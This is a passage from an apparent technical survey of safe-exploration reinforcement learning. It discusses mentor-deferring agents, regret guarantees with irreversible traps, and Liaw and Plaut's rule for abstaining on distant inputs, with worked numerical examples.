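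$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\ \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{c}{m}\,I_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $I_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by watching the mentor for $m$ steps, and $c$ is a constant. The weights add up to 1. Including recent values of $I$ gives the agent a chance to keep deferring for a whole burst of $m$ steps, because some facts come to light only after a long sequence of actions.

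Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. The agent can't keep deferring often forever, because it would gain unlimited information and it starts with finite uncertainty. Once watching the mentor no longer teaches it anything, it can predict the reward from the mentor's policy, and it switches to that policy whenever its own is worse.

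This guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached, so a dead agent also satisfies it. The researchers say they can't guarantee Mentee's overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may generalize badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own judgement.

In the fatal-button example with $p=0.1$, Mentee presses the button the first time it doesn't defer, as any Bayes-optimal agent would, and so takes a 10% risk of death. Kosoy's agent would ask first because it delegates when an action is doubtful. Mentee instead defers when it expects to learn something, regardless of the action it was about to take.

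In the maze, this difference caused no trouble, because a Bayes-optimal agent would never enter an unknown tile on its own. Mentee used the tiles that the mentor had shown to be safe. Over 20 runs, it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, who avoided traps but otherwise walked at random. Mentee was slow to return to the reward tiles after the mentor led it away, partly because of how its planner worked.

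A mentor who demonstrates actions also has an advantage over one who only forbids them. Cohen and colleagues think people would avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't recognize the danger. A mentor who can only veto might therefore allow a sequence that one asked to act would never have thought of.

The objection about knowledge applies here too, and the answer is similar to Kosoy's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designer has to trust it not to cause the disaster the agent is meant to avoid, so an agent learning to fly needs a mentor who is a pilot.

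Plaut and colleagues prove a regret guarantee that counts losses from traps. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has met before, and it assumes that what it learned in one state applies to similar ones. They prove that both the number of requests and the regret grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and no restarts. They measure regret against the mentor, with both starting from the same initial state, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the resulting loss counts as regret.

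The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions $n$ needed to describe a state increases, because regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, the average regret after a million steps is still 53% of its starting value. Kosoy's agent can become optimal with a mediocre adviser, but this one is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't escaped the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They argue that a mentor is a natural assumption where people already supervise machines, as when a doctor oversees a surgical robot.

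### Abstaining when nobody can help

There may not be enough people to supervise every machine, so Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can do alone if it can always choose to do nothing. In their model, the agent receives a new input at each step, independent of its past actions. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit by following a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The policy works at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input.

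Their first theorem is about agents that always explore first, as many standard bandit algorithms do by trying every action once. If the reward for committing at distance $x$ is $1-Lx$, and the distance of a random input has an infinite average, then an agent that commits on its first step, whatever the input, has infinite expected regret. For example, suppose the distance exceeds $R$ with probability $1/R$ for every $R\ge1$. Most inputs are close by, and the average distance is only about 15 if we cap all distances at a million. But each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 2.3 to the average, so the average without a cap is infinite.

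The proof also works if the agent commits with any fixed probability, so it would cover a Thompson sampler whose chance of committing didn't depend on distance. But it requires very rare and very distant inputs, because if the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one careless step is finite too.

The second theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if all inputs are at distance $T$ in a problem of $T$ steps. Committing may then earn 1 every time or lose about $LT$ at once. As in the fatal button example, the agent has no test or adviser, so it can find out which only by trying. One bad attempt may lose as much as the agent would forgo by abstaining on every step.

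Liaw and Plaut propose a simple rule between these extremes. The agent always abstains on inputs further away than $\ln T$. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful. Over a million steps, the trusted region has a radius of 13.8, so a single mistake loses at most about $13.8L$, which is small compared with the total possible gain. The agent is optimistic where a mistake can do only limited harm and pessimistic elsewhere, much as Kosoy recommended for agents in general.

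For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret under this rule is sublinear, but the bound is loose. With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the bound is about 1.9 million even if we ignore constants, while an agent that always abstained could lose at most a million. With a billion steps, the bound is about 43% of the most that such an agent could lose.

In place of a mentor's knowledge, the analysis assumes that the agent knows $L$ and one input at which its policy works, and that it knows doing nothing is safe. That last assumption fails for a surgical robot, which can do harm by stopping halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut discuss several such limits, including sudden changes in reward, which their smoothness assumption excludes. They also point out that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because any single loss is finite and a long enough future can make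 up for it. They suggest states the agent can never escape as a subject for further work.
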